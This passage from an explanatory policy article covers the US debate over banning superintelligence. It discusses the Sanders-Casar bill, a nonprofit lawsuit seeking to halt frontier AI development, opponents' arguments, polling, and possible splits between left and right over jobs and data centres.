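Several current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, thinks superintelligence could turn out wonderfully or terribly and doesn't want anyone to gamble on it, according to Fortune. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the present course.

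These endorsements deserve some weight because the signatories work at the companies the bill would restrict, but they don't show what most AI workers think. In Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey of 2,000 adults, 52% of respondents who worked in AI or machine learning supported unrestricted development. An even larger share of them supported slow, heavily regulated development, so some must have supported both. The sample presumably included few AI workers.

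The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors without endorsing the ban. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, said they "deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously" but that "a more measured approach is necessary". Three weeks earlier he had called for Trump and Xi to reach an enforceable deal on AI.

President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight, which puts him at odds with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as well as with Sanders. Fortune described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had failed to agree on much less sweeping rules. Democrats have since won the November midterm elections, Reuters reported, so the next Congress may be more receptive. But the bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it, and Trump could still veto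 it. None of the three rival proposals for regulating frontier AI that were before Congress in early December would ban superintelligence.

The sponsors may care more about the next presidential election. Wu (2026), in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*, reports that progressives see the ban as a priority for potential Democratic candidates, and quotes Sanders as saying that "candidates have got to start talking about it now".

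### The lawsuit

Other opponents of frontier AI have gone to court. On 12 November 2026, the consumer group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs want to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

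If the nonprofits won, they could get a halt without a vote in Congress. A judge would have to decide which models count as the most advanced, with less technical help than a regulator would have. An order against five American companies would leave Chinese developers free to continue. And if courts treat executives' warnings as evidence against their companies, lawyers will probably advise executives to stop giving them.

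### Why people oppose the proposals

Some critics think superintelligence is too far off to need a ban. Sriram Krishnan, then a White House AI adviser, called the Statement on Superintelligence a "Stop AI" letter, although he had also said he didn't expect even AGI soon. Mowshowitz points out that these positions are hard to reconcile, since a ban on something nobody could build for years would hardly affect today's companies. Krishnan could answer that a badly drafted ban would stop ordinary AI too, as the first summary of the Sanders-Casar bill might have done. Still, his timeline is harder to defend now that OpenAI's president has suggested that Astra might qualify as AGI.

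Other sceptics think warnings of an apocalypse are a form of hype for the industry. According to Axios, they want society to concentrate on AI's effects on people. Those effects are a reason to regulate present harms, but they don't show that the larger danger is imaginary.

Trump's main objection is that the United States would lose a race with China. "We're leading now over China by a lot," he said at the UN, and he intends to keep that lead. Some company leaders say their support depends on what others do. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders introduced in March, cites two of them in its findings. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies had paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would be "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did.

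Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, thinks competition makes a deal more urgent. He called for "an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards". Balara (2025) reports that 8 in 10 registered voters wanted a careful approach to AI, while 2 in 10 preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. The poll didn't measure whether voters would accept falling behind.

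Many politicians want to regulate AI without prohibiting it, which is the most popular position in the polls. The Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen, quoted in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), wants to "pump the brakes until we have rules in place", including rules that require safeguards and comprehensive testing. Like Aguirre's strictest licences, such rules could amount to a temporary ban if they required developers to prove they could control their systems and none could do so.

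Some people oppose a tools-only policy because they think it is too weak. Scher and colleagues, for example, would forbid training even large question-answering models. Sanders wants an "immediate PAUSE on advanced AI development" as well as the permanent ban. Supporters of the Statement don't all agree on an immediate pause. Mowshowitz signed it but reads it as a demand that nobody build anything that might plausibly be a superintelligence, not as a call to pause now.

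### Where left and right may part

The coalition against superintelligence includes people who agree on little else, such as Sanders and Bannon. Both also oppose data centres. Among voters, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans think AI is developing too fast, according to Labow, and similar shares of both parties want the government to keep it under human control.

The coalition could split over state power, since many conservatives distrust new federal agencies like the department that the Sanders-Casar bill would create. Republican voters seem less opposed to government control than this suggests. The AI Policy Institute found that 61% of them preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones, compared with 67% of Democrats. The parties differed more over export controls on AI, which 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats supported. Republicans may therefore find it easier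 to support limits that legislators present as national security measures.

Supporters could also split over jobs, because AI doesn't need to be superintelligent to replace a worker. In the Associated Press article *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, says he fears "a train of self-driving trucks" on the interstate. Those trucks would be narrow systems, so a tools-only policy would probably allow them. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed other measures for workers like Theusch, including a public fund financed by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. A conservative who wants to ban superintelligence may well reject that tax.

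The fight over data centres has drawn in both parties, and New York and Texas have each paused permits for large ones. But people oppose them for different reasons. Sanders' data centre bill would halt construction until Congress passed laws to make AI products safe, prevent job losses and share the industry's wealth. New data centres would also have to create union jobs, avoid raising electricity bills or harming the environment, and receive no government subsidies. Somebody who objects only to higher electricity bills might stop opposing a data centre once the company agreed to pay for its own power. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, support for banning local data centres fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative included safety rules and job protections.

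A halt to construction would also conflict with the promise to keep useful tools. Sanders' data centre bill covers any site that develops or runs AI models at scale, whatever the models do, so it would delay a new data centre for cancer screening as well as one for general agents.
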